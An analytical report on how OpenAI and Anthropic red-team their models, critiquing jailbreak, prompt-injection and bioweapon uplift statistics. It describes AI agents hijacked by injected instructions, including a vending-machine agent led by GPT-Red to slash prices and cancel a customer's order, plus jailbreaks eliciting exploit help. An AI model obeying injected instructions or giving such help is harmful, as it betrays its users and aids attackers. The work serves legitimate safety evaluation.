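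These scores measure only the model's trained behavior. OpenAI also placed two systems around the model, a fast classifier that detects whether a conversation concerns biology and a slower monitor that determines whether the content is dangerous. The monitor's test set also included reused jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor. On this set, the monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous examples, and 64.7% of the examples it flagged were dangerous.

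Multiplying the model's failure rate (12% of prompts) by the monitor's (16% of dangerous replies missed) gives about 2%, which is not a reliable estimate of how often attacks get through both. The figures come from different test sets, and the calculation assumes that the two failures are unrelated. An attacker who knows about both layers will look for something that defeats both, and may then succeed far more than 2% of the time. Measuring how hard that is requires testing the whole system.

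The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did tests of this kind. OpenAI says that a UK AISI team with skills in both AI red teaming and biosecurity searched for universal jailbreaks in prototypes of its systems. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round, and the team attacked again. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, with meetings about once a week. Repeated rounds help improve a system, but once a developer has repaired everything the testers found, their findings describe an earlier version, and somebody has to attack the repaired one to learn how strong it is.

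After releasing the agent, OpenAI also ran a bug bounty on it. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several different jailbreaks. Participants had to apply or be invited. Unlike open-ended probing, the bounty had an exact definition of success. But testing began on 29 July, twelve days after the launch, so the bounty could not have informed the decision to release the agent.

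### Web pages that give orders

The other large danger for an agent that reads web pages was indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material the agent will read. OpenAI had several cybersecurity organisations attack the agent this way while its own staff did the same, concentrating on attacks that could steal a user's data. This is close to red teaming in the old computer security sense. OpenAI does not name the organisations, and it withholds details of the attacks to avoid helping future attackers.

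The scores based on this work give outsiders some evidence to judge by. The agent ignored irrelevant instructions 95% of the time in cases that OpenAI built from scenarios the red teamers had identified. Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, did so 82% or 89% of the time, depending on the model it used. The new agent did less well against attempts to steal data.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 |
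|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions | 95% | 89% |
| Resisting theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Resisting theft of data the agent would have to fetch | 67% | 75% |

By these measures, the newer product was better at ignoring distractions and worse at protecting data. OpenAI says the scores leave out its other defences, such as monitors and requiring users to confirm certain actions. The agent scored 99.5% on OpenAI's synthetic examples. Those used a text browser and the others a visual one, so the gap between 99.5% and 95% might come from the browser, the red teamers' ingenuity or both.

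### Nine thousand hours, or five thousand

GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) quotes the GPT-5 system card's total of more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers and experts across all of OpenAI's red teaming campaigns. The priorities included planning violent attacks, jailbreaks that reliably get past the safeguards, prompt injection and biological weapons.

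If the 400 people shared the 9,000 hours equally, each worked about 22 hours, which is within the range that GPT-4's testers gave Murgia. The typical tester may therefore have worked no longer in 2025 than in 2023. GPT-5's total hours were more than four times the highest estimate for GPT-4, and the growth came from the number of people. But the hours might have been split unevenly, with a few dozen specialists spending weeks on the model and hundreds of others spending an afternoon.

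SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* (2025) cites an OpenAI spokesperson for a smaller total of about 5,000 hours, covering both internal and external red teaming. If the figure covers both, it contradicts the larger total, which is for external testers alone.

Most likely, the spokesperson was counting something narrower, such as one campaign or one type of risk, and the published reports omitted that qualification. The total may also depend on how OpenAI divided the testing between products, since UK AISI's attacks on the biological safeguards continued through the releases of both the agent and GPT-5. Neither CyberScoop nor SC Media gives a breakdown that would settle this. The 9,000-hour figure is the better one to cite because OpenAI published it in the card and stated whose work it covered.

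Neither number measures how well GPT-5 withstood the testing. A tester might spend an hour learning the interface, writing up a finding or asking questions that the model immediately refuses to answer.

At least three outside groups claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release, according to SC Media. One of them, the security company SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and scored the model at 2.4% for security and 13.6% for safety. Microsoft's red team had found that GPT-5 had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because SPLX's low scores were for the model without any safety instructions from the business deploying it. With a basic set of instructions, the scores rose to 43.4% and 57.1%. SPLX also sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in finding problems.

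When CyberScoop asked about SPLX's results, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had tested GPT-5 with StrongReject, an academic benchmark for jailbreaks. OpenAI runs the test by inserting a known jailbreak into a request that the model should refuse. OpenAI had reported a few weeks earlier that o3 gave safe replies at least 98% of the time on StrongReject, and GPT-5's results were comparable. A model that does this well against known jailbreaks can still fail on its first day against people who invent new ones.

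## GPT-6 Astra in 2026, attacked by other models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A jailbreak of Astra could therefore do more damage than one of GPT-5. OpenAI had measured its red teaming of GPT-5 in hours of human work, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mainly reports computing time, because other AI models did much of the attacking.

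People still attack OpenAI's models too, and the card applies the term "red-teaming" (or "red-team") to at least seven activities.

| Activity | Who attacks | What they attack or test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks with jailbreaks and prompt injections | GPT-Red and other attacker models | Mostly the model without its outer safeguards |
| Reuse of old red-team prompts | Nobody new | The model's refusals in biology |
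| Internal searches for jailbreaks | OpenAI's staff and software | The model together with its safeguards |
| Jailbreak testing under contract | Four private firms | The model together with its safeguards |
| Manual attacks on "dots", agents that run on Astra | People inside and outside OpenAI | The agents' handling of private data and permissions |
| Tests in "red-team environments" | Apollo Research | The model's tendency to deceive |
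| "Cyber red-teaming" | Astra itself, on a user's behalf | Systems that the user has permission to attack |

OpenAI also lists "red-teaming" alongside its biology evaluations but does not describe it. The company mostly calls the work of two other outside testers, SecureBio and Irregular, "external evaluation".

### A model trained to attack

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly with prompt injections. OpenAI's July post *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the training as self-play, in which GPT-Red and a varied group of defending models learned at the same time. For each practice scenario, OpenAI decided what GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email or part of a web page, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward when its attack worked. A defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it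 could not earn a reward by refusing to do anything.

As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards, so GPT-Red had to find new ones. The automated attacker that Perez and colleagues built in 2022 could keep using the one formula that worked because its target didn't change.

OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra, and continued the approach with Astra. It had used weaker versions of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that customers don't get a system with its malicious skills.

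The July post includes two demonstrations of GPT-Red. In the first, OpenAI rebuilt prompt injection scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues (2025) and compared GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 with those of human red teamers. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red teamers in 13%. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side had, and software can try far more often than a person. In the second, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

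GPT-5.6 Sol, which Astra replaced as OpenAI's top model, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. But for one class of direct attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered, OpenAI says only that the success rate is now below 10%. The average failure rate across many attacks can be very low even if one type still works fairly often.

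### Why half the prompts came from another attacker

A developer can use an attacker model for both training and testing. In training, the attacker writes attacks and the developer rewards the new model for resisting them. In testing, the attacker writes more attacks and the developer counts how many succeed. If the developer uses the same attacker for both, a good test score may show only that the new model has learned that attacker's habits, and it may still do badly against other attackers.

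OpenAI dealt with this problem in its static jailbreak test, which uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Each model's score is the share of attacks it refused to help with.

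| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI gives one combined score per category for both halves, so readers can't see how Astra did against the held-out attacker alone. In the worst case, Astra refused every prompt from the familiar attackers and all of its failures were on the other half, which would put its score there at 83% in cybersecurity and about 95% in high-risk biology. Those would still be large improvements on GPT-5.6 Sol's overall scores. However, OpenAI does not say how much the held-out attacker resembles the others, and two attackers from the same company may produce similar prompts.

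The gap between the columns exaggerates Astra's progress. OpenAI points out that the earlier models' low scores are expected, because the attackers wrote these prompts to defeat those models. The prompts weren't written to defeat Astra, and an attacker that could practise on it would probably do better. The test also leaves out the classifiers and other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so it doesn't show how often a customer's jailbreak would succeed.

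### Surviving every attempt

OpenAI's multi-turn test is harder. The attackers talk with the model and change their approach based on its answers. OpenAI allows *n* attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them.

This is the attack success rate at *n* attempts, but counting the defender's successes instead of the attacker's. The rule suits the threat because someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one successful conversation.

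OpenAI plots the results and says that Astra did better than earlier models. It held these attackers out of training and says they were "quite different" from the ones it trained on, so it considers the results promising evidence that the training carries over to new attacks. This is a stronger claim than it makes for the static test. OpenAI says it derived the attackers from "internal red-teaming exercises", but doesn't say whether people or software carried out those exercises.

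### Prompt injections from GPT-Red and from Gray Swan

OpenAI reports two tests of indirect prompt injection, one using its own attacks and one using an outside company's. In the first, which uses GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for what appears to be GPT-5.6 Sol.

Gray Swan, a company that builds automated red teaming tools, tested Astra on 1,810 curated indirect prompt injection attacks from its IPI Arena. The attacks try to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money without permission. Gray Swan estimated the probability that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged over the malicious goals. This probability was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tested version of Astra had its safeguards enabled, but OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.6 Sol did too.

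Astra's improvement looks much larger in OpenAI's test than in Gray Swan's. At OpenAI's rates, an attacker making 15 independent attempts would have about a 44% chance of succeeding against the older model and 3% against Astra, a fourteenfold fall. Gray Swan's figures fell about threefold. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differ, but the gap is what you would expect if Astra learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks better than other attacks. Gray Swan's result is therefore the better guide to how Astra would do against an unfamiliar attacker.

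Even Gray Swan's test may overstate Astra's robustness. The attacks came from arena rounds held by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so the attackers could not adapt them to Astra. But these attacks were also selected, and may be more effective than those an agent would usually encounter.

### People found what GPT-Red missed

On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the card about dots, agents that run on Astra around the clock, read their user's messages and act without waiting for a request. An agent like this will meet many emails from strangers. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack dots in two ways:

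- In the bulk test, each of 100 runs delivered 500 simulated emails, of which 166 were attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded.
- In the iterative test, GPT-Red repeatedly revised one email after seeing how the agent had responded to the previous version. It made 2,638 valid attempts in 100 chains, and none succeeded.

OpenAI gave GPT-Red a lot of help, including the rules for when dots must ask the user's permission. Still, attempts within a chain are variations on one idea, so the 100 chains are a better measure of the sample size than the 2,638 attempts. Zero successes in 100 independent chains is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% per chain. Astra had also trained against GPT-Red's kind of attack, and OpenAI does not mention a held-out attacker in this test.

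Human testers posed as coworkers, marketplace websites and other automated agents, and tried to hijack dots or extract private data. Many of their attacks failed, including every attempt to send data from an OpenAI address to a Gmail address, but the early testing revealed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the rules and reran some of the scenarios, and the changes worked in those. It says it is still addressing "known vulnerabilities". It defends the launch by saying that the attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques, and that they were often hard to reproduce.

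In July's comparison, GPT-Red beat people by 84% to 13%. The dots results don't reverse that finding, because the people could use calendars, shopping sites and several channels at once, while GPT-Red wrote emails. But they suggest that a developer who relied on GPT-Red alone would have missed some of the weaknesses.

### What 200,000 GPU-hours measures

The tests of Astra's cyber and biological safeguards covered the whole system, with the classifiers in place. OpenAI retried old jailbreaks, varied them systematically and searched automatically for new ones, especially universal jailbreaks. Its red teamers could often read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which an outside attacker cannot see, so they could better tell why an attack had failed.

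The old cyber jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful attacks on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. However, the search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it has added mitigations and is still testing them. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks it found, how much help Astra gave or how well the mitigations have worked.

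OpenAI estimates that one measured portion of the automated work used 200,000 "A100e" GPU-hours, meaning hours on a chip equivalent to Nvidia's A100. That is almost 23 years on one such chip, or a little over eight days on a thousand. The figure counts only the computing Astra used to respond to the attacks. It excludes the models that wrote the attacks, the helper models and all automated testing outside the measured portion.

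The 200,000 GPU-hours, like GPT-5's 9,000 hours of human testing, measure effort rather than results. Readers can't convert them into a number of attacks without knowing how much computing each attack took. They would cover 12 million attempts at one GPU-minute each, but only 200,000 at one GPU-hour each. The total can also rise from one card to the next with no extra testing, because a larger model that reasons at greater length uses more GPU-hours to answer the same prompts. It can fall even as testing improves, because more efficient attackers such as GPT-Red achieve more with the same amount of computing, as OpenAI notes.

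OpenAI says it wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to discover a universal jailbreak. The time its own red teamers took to find one would be direct evidence of whether it met that aim. The card includes the total time spent on part of the search, but not how far into the search any jailbreak was found.

### Four firms and no qualifying jailbreak

OpenAI also had four unnamed private red teaming organisations look for jailbreaks, which is red teaming in the computer security sense. They combined human expertise with automated testing, and OpenAI says it has longstanding relationships with them.

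The firms had grey-box access, which reveals more than a customer sees but less than the developer knows. When the system blocked a request, they could see which stage of the safeguards had stopped it, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only that the request failed. This feedback lets testers work on one layer at a time, so an unsuccessful search by them is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than an equally long unsuccessful search by ordinary users. OpenAI does not say how long the firms searched or how many people took part.

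OpenAI judged the severity of any jailbreak in two parts:

1. It assessed "coverage gain" against its policies, which seems to mean how much forbidden help the jailbreak made available.
2. If there was a gain, it checked how far the jailbreak had damaged the model's abilities. For cybersecurity, it used a small part of ExploitBench for screening and then the full benchmark.

The second check makes sense because some jailbreaks degrade the model's output so much that its forbidden answers are useless. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in OpenAI's capability tests, so a much lower score under a jailbreak would indicate that the jailbreak had either reduced the model's ability or left some safeguards working.

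OpenAI reports that the four firms identified no jailbreaks "that met these criteria", which is a narrower claim than finding no jailbreaks. The claim could still be true if one firm had got Astra to answer two forbidden requests out of a hundred, and another had got answers to most of the hundred but the exploits it received didn't work. Both would be jailbreaks in the usual sense. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds or how many jailbreaks, if any, fell short of them.

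The criteria are reasonable for deciding what to fix first, since a broad jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact is the most dangerous kind. They are less useful for judging whether skilled people got past the safeguards. A narrow jailbreak could still matter if it unlocked a single serious request. OpenAI says elsewhere in the card that it also tracks task-specific failures that enable an important step toward severe harm, but it gives no results from the four firms for these failures.

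### Red teaming as a job for the model

In its discussion of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for giving vetted security workers fuller access, the card uses "cyber red-teaming" to mean work that Astra does for users, rather than attacks on Astra. One example is testing a system's defences with its owner's permission. Astra completed 7.4% of these tasks with ordinary access and 76.9% with Daybreak Blue, a tier for defensive work. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 8% and 66%.

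OpenAI wants the 76.9% to be high for approved users and low for everyone else. It is not an attack success rate, and it does not show that Astra's safeguards collapsed. In the appendix on dots, OpenAI reports that its safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and red teaming. OpenAI thus treats this activity as a risk to block when an unapproved customer asks for it, even though it does the same thing in its own safety testing.

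The figures for red teaming belong to Daybreak Blue, a confusing name because there is also a Daybreak Red tier for more advanced authorised work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI began offering selected Daybreak Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws.

### The launch summary and the later cards

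OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) as a separate post on launch day and opened the system card with nearly the same text. The overview mentions red teaming twice.

The card's summary states that OpenAI ran new rounds of automated red teaming "to validate our improvements". Someone who read only this would assume that the attacks had failed, because the summary leaves out the new jailbreaks, described in the body of the card, that drew out help with exploits. The summary also cites external jailbreak testing as part of its evidence that Astra is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. The body doesn't compare the two models in the four firms' work, so the support for that claim has to come from other tests, such as Gray Swan's.

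The other mention concerns human red teaming. According to the summary, Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests drawn from real use and from "adversarial human red-teaming". But in the body, OpenAI mentions only examples from real use when it describes its main set of difficult requests. It lists red teaming among the sources for the biology refusal test, where Astra scored 0.998 for safe answers to severe requests and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943. OpenAI doesn't say there whether people or programs wrote the red team prompts, or what share of the test they account for. The summary may refer to this test or to one that the body doesn't describe.

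Two days before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported the cybersecurity result from the static test, in which GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Those figures match the card, but interpreting them requires the card's explanation that the prompts were designed to beat the older models.

OpenAI has continued to publish jailbreak tests since then. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card from 7 October for updates to two cheaper models, has sections on multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection. Another card covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's admission that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". According to the post, the adjustment only partly made up for the loss. Astra's good results in September therefore didn't carry over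 to its successor, even though OpenAI already had GPT-Red and a large collection of old attacks for training and testing.

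## Claude and biological weapons, tested by expert ratings and uplift trials

Since early 2023, Anthropic has tested whether its Claude models can help with biological weapons. It has used expert probing, automated tests and uplift trials. It usually reports these separately, but some of its names for them are misleading.

Anthropic's July 2023 post *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* describes the 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts mentioned earlier. Anthropic and the experts first defined what information would be dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be. A single alarming answer mattered little, because causing harm usually takes many accurate pieces of information. The experts then probed the model and Anthropic developed quantitative evaluations, so even in this early project "red teaming" referred to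 both activities.

The experts found that the model sometimes produced expert-level knowledge, though not often in most of the areas they studied. Anthropic thought that the help a model gave beyond what the internet offered was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and that serious risks might be two to three years away. It published no figures, but said it would be very important to run uplift trials repeatedly, measuring how much models speed up harmful work compared with a search engine.

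### The Frontier Red Team

The 2023 post also announced that Anthropic was expanding a research team for this work. That team, now called the Frontier Red Team, does much more than attack models. In *Strategic warning for AI risk*, it compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on a biology benchmark with a human baseline, reports small controlled studies, and summarises the views of biodefence experts. In one of the studies, novices with the model did somewhat better than those without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

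Attributing a finding to the Frontier Red Team therefore identifies the department but not the method. The finding could be a benchmark score, an expert's opinion or a measured difference between two groups of people.

Outside Anthropic, "red teaming" has also referred to a randomised trial. RAND (2024) had teams of researchers play malign non-state actors planning a biological attack. It randomly assigned teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and experts scored the plans. RAND calls this a "red-teaming exercise", which is fair because the teams played an adversary, but readers might not guess from the name that it had a control group. Biosecurity contractors already had clearer terms. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023), given to a US Senate forum, lists red teaming, developing evaluations and running controlled experiments as separate services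 that Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, provided to AI developers.

### Three kinds of evidence about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, together with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Its policy on catastrophic risks required it to ask whether either model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a biological weapon. If it couldn't rule this out, it would release the model with a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level.)

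Anthropic's card for the two models reports the expert red teaming, the question sets and the uplift trial separately. For the red teaming, biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte spent three days in long conversations with standard and helpful-only versions of the models. The exercise had no pass mark, and the specialists wrote a report on whether releasing the models without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased it at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but that both models still made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

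Nobody played an adversary in the question sets. In one set, Opus 4 answered 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons better than human experts, one fewer than Claude Sonnet 3.7 and well below Anthropic's threshold of 27. Anthropic describes its knowledge tests in general as automated, but outside experts graded these answers by hand, which is why Anthropic considers the scores unreliable.

Another set, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of multiple-choice questions with images, on which experts average 22.1%. Opus 4 scored higher, but so had Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic concluded that the test was saturated, meaning it could no longer help rule out danger. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports the same problem with most public multiple-choice tests in this area. Models mostly scored below experts on them in early 2023 and soon approached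 perfect scores. Epoch AI does not count the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated, apparently because it judges saturation by whether models are close to a perfect score, while Anthropic judges it by whether they have passed the experts.

Anthropic also had Opus 4 work through two long tasks with software tools. On one, its best score in five attempts was 0.83, above the 0.80 threshold Anthropic had set as a sign of dangerous capability.

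These results are not fully independent of one another, because Deloitte did the expert red teaming, wrote the 33 questions, helped develop the long tasks and graded the uplift trial. If its staff misjudged which steps are hardest for a novice, the same mistake could affect all four evaluations.

### The acquisition trial

For the uplift trial, Anthropic hired participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

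| Group | Average score | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk.

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was therefore on the acceptable side of the lower threshold. Anthropic still considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3, and released the model with those protections as a precaution. That was sensible, given how uncertain the ratio was, but it means the threshold alone did not determine Anthropic's decision.

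The card doesn't say whether Anthropic assigned participants to groups at random, or whether the graders knew which plans came from people with access to Claude. If the Claude group had stronger participants, or if graders expected its plans to be better, the ratio would overstate the model's effect.

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists this trial for Anthropic but none for the other six. One of those six, OpenAI, had reported its randomised trial with GPT-4o a year earlier, so the list may count only trials of newer models.

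### How an uplift ratio works

An uplift ratio compares the average scores of two groups:

uplift ratio = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

For Opus 4, this ratio is 63% ÷ 25%, or 2.52. Anthropic's figure of 2.53 presumably comes from unrounded scores. The difference between the two scores is 38 percentage points, and developers call both the ratio and the difference "uplift".

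The ratio depends heavily on the control group's score. A rise from 2% to 6% gives a ratio of 3, while a rise from 50% to 90% gives only 1.8, even though it is ten times as large in percentage points. When the control score is very low, a tiny change in it can double or halve the ratio.

A higher control score creates the opposite problem by limiting how large the ratio can be. Scores can't exceed 100%, so with a control score of 25% the highest possible ratio is 4. No model could have reached Anthropic's upper threshold of 5 in this trial. Anthropic's alternative threshold is a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a difference of 80 percentage points, it could not have been reached either, since the largest possible difference was 75.

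Small groups make these problems worse. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's ratio would have been 2.8, at the edge of the range that Anthropic called acceptable. In a group of eight, one participant scoring 20 points lower, perhaps because of a bad day or giving up early, would have caused that change.

Anthropic doesn't explain what its "± 13%" measures. If it is the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation), the most favourable of the usual meanings, and each group had nine people, a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. If it is the uncertainty in each average, the interval is wider. In either case, the trial supports the claim that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but it can't show whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8.

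The rubric also affects the result. Anthropic says Sonnet 3.7's ratio was 1.53 under "Deloitte's updated rubric", so ratios from different cards are comparable only if the graders used the same version of the rubric.

### Plans on paper and work in a laboratory

Anthropic concedes that written trials are "substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios", because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested hands-on skill directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4. The models did not have safety classifiers.

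The participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks, with no instructions beyond the goals and safety training. Three tasks formed a core sequence that modelled the main steps in producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

| | Claude Opus 4 trial | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8–10 per group | 76 with internet only, 77 with models |
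| Time | Up to two days | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Task | Writing a plan | Carrying out laboratory work |
| Measure | Average score on a rubric | Share who completed the core sequence |
| Internet only | 25% | 6.6% |
| With a model | 63% | 5.2% |
| Ratio | 2.53 | 0.79 |

The 6.6% and 5.2% are five people and four people. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or raising it about two and a half times. Two more completions in the group with models would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to about 1.2. A trial with 153 participants can have the same problem as one with 20 if hardly anyone succeeds.

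Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of people to finish without models and 40.4% to finish with them, far more than did. At the completion rate they saw without models, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore evidence against a dramatic effect, but it does not show that the models were useless.

Some of the other results suggest a modest benefit. More people succeeded with models than without at four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after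 seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the planned comparison.

The participants' opinions were consistent with this. Those with models found them less helpful as the weeks went on, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

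The two trials don't contradict each other, because they measured different things. A plan trial tests whether a model helps someone write a plan that experts rate more highly, not whether the person could carry it out. A model's fluent, well-organised prose might raise the score without making success much more likely. A laboratory trial tests whether people do better at the physical work. But the one by Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks, so it can't show whether a novice could complete a whole project, with or without a model.

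It also tested mid-2025 models on people with only four hours of training in using them. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and it doesn't show that a 2026 model is safe. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all three developers, was one of the funders and had a seat on the advisory board. According to the paper, funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

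### What remained in the 2026 cards

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The CB-1 threshold is close to the question Anthropic asked about Opus 4. A model at CB-2 can stand in for the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

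Anthropic kept both expert red teaming and uplift trials after the change. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and its card for Opus 4.6 list them under separate headings, along with red teaming by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, also separates the two. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of that card, more than a dozen experts gave the model a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, which meant it saved meaningful time but did not consistently offer new insights.

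In the main Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic reported the number of critical failures in participants' written protocols, which avoids dividing by a small control score. Participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5, and none produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, so differences of about one failure may reflect chance or the particular participants.

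Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* covers one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them and is available to a small number of vetted partners. The biology and chemistry tests measured the underlying model's capabilities, and Anthropic tests attacks on the safeguards separately.

| Anthropic's name | What happened | Group without the model |
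|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming | Specialists, some from Deloitte, probed the model and rated its help | None |
| Catastrophic biological scenario uplift trial | Five teams of three developed scenarios | None described |
| Novel chemical agent uplift trial | Ten chemists worked independently | Three of the ten |
| Beneficial red teaming tabletop exercise | Six biologists, each paired with a language model expert, designed a defence against a crop disease | None |
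| Automated evaluations | The model answered questions and completed set tasks | Not applicable, though some tests had human scores for comparison |

In the biological "uplift trial", the teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, and outside experts graded their work. Anthropic mentions no team that worked without the model, so despite its name this was a set of ratings rather than a controlled comparison. The chemistry trial had a control group, though of only three people. Anthropic says the model gave significant uplift over that group but reports no ratio.

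Participants in the "beneficial red teaming" exercise tried to protect a crop rather than attack anything. The exercise tested whether general biologists with the model could match leading specialists who also had it. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

Anthropic considers this its strongest single sign of CB-2 capability and suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The evidence is weaker than this implies. If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five, and the 72.5 days is the graders' estimate, since no team did the task without AI.

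### How Anthropic reached "CB-1 but not CB-2"

Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5 passes the CB-1 threshold. It treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities by default, because it could not rule them out for earlier, weaker models and has no compelling evidence that Mythos 5 lacks them. Automated tests give this decision some support. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the model scored 56%, while experts scored 22.1%. A statement that a Claude model "reached" CB-1 therefore means that Anthropic decided to apply the matching safeguards, not that a trial measured a novice's chances of building a weapon.

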